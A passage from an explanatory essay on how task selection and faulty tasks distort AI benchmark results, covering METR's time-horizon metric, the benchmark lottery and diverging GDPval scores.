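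The faults can raise scores as well as lower them. In eight months, the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and the higher rate equals about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of these had tests that accepted incomplete solutions. On tasks with tests that were too strict, the model may have guessed the required details or seen the original solution in training. A developer therefore can't correct the score by adding 30 points or dividing by 0.7.

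OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write new tasks specifically for testing models. Such tasks should be fairer, but they would no longer be sampled from work that somebody needed done.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports AI performance as a length of time instead of a percentage. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and a model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, METR's researchers reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

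Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the exact definition. Let $D$ be a distribution of tasks, $T_i$ the human time for task $i$ and $y_i$ the model's result on it. The model's chance of success on tasks of length $t$ is

$$p(t) = \operatorname{E}_{i \sim D}[\,y_i \mid T_i = t\,]$$

and the time horizon is the value of $t$ at which $p(t)$ is one half. The distribution $D$ is part of the definition, so a model has a different time horizon for each population of tasks.

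METR's original method fits a curve to each model's results:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) also uses the curve to calculate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

With the human times given above, the usual statistical model fits this curve exactly, with a time horizon of one hour and a $\beta$ of 1. The 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Giving the three difficulty levels equal weight would lower the AI model's average score to 50%, but its time horizon would still be one hour. This is an advantage over an average score, because the evaluator doesn't have to know how common tasks of each length are.

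The time horizon does depend on which tasks of each length are in the suite. Suppose another model, also with a $\beta$ of 1, solves 80% of tidy one-hour tasks, which have clear instructions and all the files in one place, but only 20% of messy ones. Its time horizon is four hours on tidy tasks and 15 minutes on messy ones. If half of the one-hour tasks in the population are messy, the horizon for the whole population is one hour, and a suite of only tidy tasks would overstate it by a factor of four.

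The suite that METR used until 2026 had 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks. They came from the existing collections RE-Bench and HCAST and a set of shorter software tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR (2026) acknowledges that the distribution of tasks that the suite samples is not well defined, and that all the tasks are self-contained, whereas most human tasks that take months require collaboration. A model with a time horizon of three years on such a suite might therefore be unable to do much of what a person does in three years.

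Long tasks are also scarce, because paying people to attempt them is expensive. *How to game the METR plot* criticises readers for drawing large conclusions from a stretch of the original curve that contained 14 tasks. With 14 independent tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of the measured success rate is 13 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours, but METR estimated its time horizon at 59 minutes because it solved none that took two to four hours. On the 228-task suite, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

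Reliable performance is harder still to measure. METR estimates that measuring a time horizon for 99% success would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, and that far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty. If 2% were impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. If the share of impossible tasks were as large as the share of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, no model would have an 80% horizon.

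#### How much the suite affects the trend

The growth in time horizons seems less sensitive to the method than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

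This would be expected if an error multiplies every model's time horizon by the same number, because the doubling time then stays the same. The result is weaker evidence about a different population of tasks, since all the variations used METR's tasks. If models improved faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones, their doubling times on the two kinds would differ, and reanalyzing a suite of tidy tasks could not reveal the difference.

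METR expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR (2026) found that the new estimates were generally within the old confidence intervals, although the trend looked a little different. This is a weak test of how the choice of tasks affects the estimates, because 155 of the 228 tasks were also in the old suite.

Nguyen and Fithian found that even among the existing tasks, difficulty doesn't rise steadily with the time humans need. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models and compared it with the human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so it is much easier for a model to go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same pattern. A new batch might contain another range where difficulty hardly rises, and there a small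 improvement in ability would look like a large jump in time horizon.

Outside software, the time a task takes humans may be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply its method to video-understanding tasks, where human time and AI success were only weakly related, and later work that found little connection across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. When the relationship is this weak, the curve of AI success against human time is nearly flat, so a slight change in the tasks can greatly shift the point where the curve crosses 50%.

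METR's November report includes tasks that require judgement, some of which can't be marked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at these tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But a few such ratings aren't enough to calculate a growth rate, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

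Time horizons based on recorded use are much shorter than those from METR's suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success. Those based on METR's scale were 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference may come from the method, because Naam's figures for METR's scale are conversions from another index. Task selection could also account for a lot of it, since the same model's horizons differed by a factor of 16 in the example of tidy and messy tasks. OpenAI's staff also choose what to delegate, so their log doesn't cover all research work either. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart overestimate what AI can do on real research tasks. This is reasonable if it refers to the length of tasks that staff at these two companies can hand over today, but it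 isn't evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

### Whether the choice of benchmarks decides the winner

Since no single benchmark covers general ability, people often combine several. The benchmarks they choose are also a sample, which is usually very small and isn't random.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) call the resulting problem the "benchmark lottery". In *The Benchmark Lottery*, they show that the relative performance of algorithms can change significantly when researchers choose different benchmark tasks. For example, suppose model X beats model Y by 5 points on six of ten relevant benchmarks and loses by 5 points on the other four. X is better on average, but if an evaluator picks three of the ten at random, Y will have the higher average a third of the time. A developer who wants Y to win can pick three of the four benchmarks where Y leads without reporting anything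 false.

The choice of tasks matters much less if one underlying ability explains most of the results, because a few benchmarks are then enough to predict a model's position on the rest. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on a version of this idea. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, it uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one measure, which is harder to interpret than a time horizon but doesn't depend on a single suite of tasks.

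In the invented population, both views can be right, depending on which models are compared. Model B is as good as A on easy and hard tasks and better on medium ones, so no choice of benchmarks can put A ahead. But A would beat model C by 5 points on a benchmark of easy tasks and lose to it by 60 on one of hard tasks. An index built mainly from the results of models like A and B would fit those models well, but that fit would not reveal that the index might describe C poorly.

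Gringras's study of safety benchmarks, in which a model's standing depended heavily on the benchmark, is closer to the case of A and C. Success on many benchmarks may also reflect what developers have been training for. Epoch AI, a research group, looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress and found one on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics. These fields are good targets for reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check the answers. Epoch AI did not find an acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test where models have no external tools, although there was too little earlier data for a firm conclusion. It cautions that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. An index made only of programming and mathematics benchmarks could be highly consistent and still miss such a difference.

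Averaging benchmarks with equal weight also treats a 5-point gain on any of them as equally useful. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who objected that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

Even two benchmarks with the same stated population can disagree. Mercor has extended GDPval with tasks of its own, and its description of the extended version is the same as for the original: 44 occupations in nine sectors. Mercor gives these scores for five models:

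| Model | Original GDPval | Mercor's extended version | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 71.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 72.0% |

Six of the ten pairs of models change order. Chance could explain some of these reversals, because the top four models on the original are within 1.5 points of each other, and with 213 tasks the standard error of a single score could be as large as 2.5 points. Chance is a less likely explanation for Fable 5, which is about 6 points behind the next model on the original but first on the extended version. The new tasks may suit it better, or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the original tasks, which are public. The marking could also contribute, since Mercor uses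 another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to judge GDPval.

Grok 4.6 leads on the original tasks, Fable 5 leads on the extended version, and Opus 5 has the highest average without leading on either. The list of occupations therefore doesn't determine which model is best at the work.
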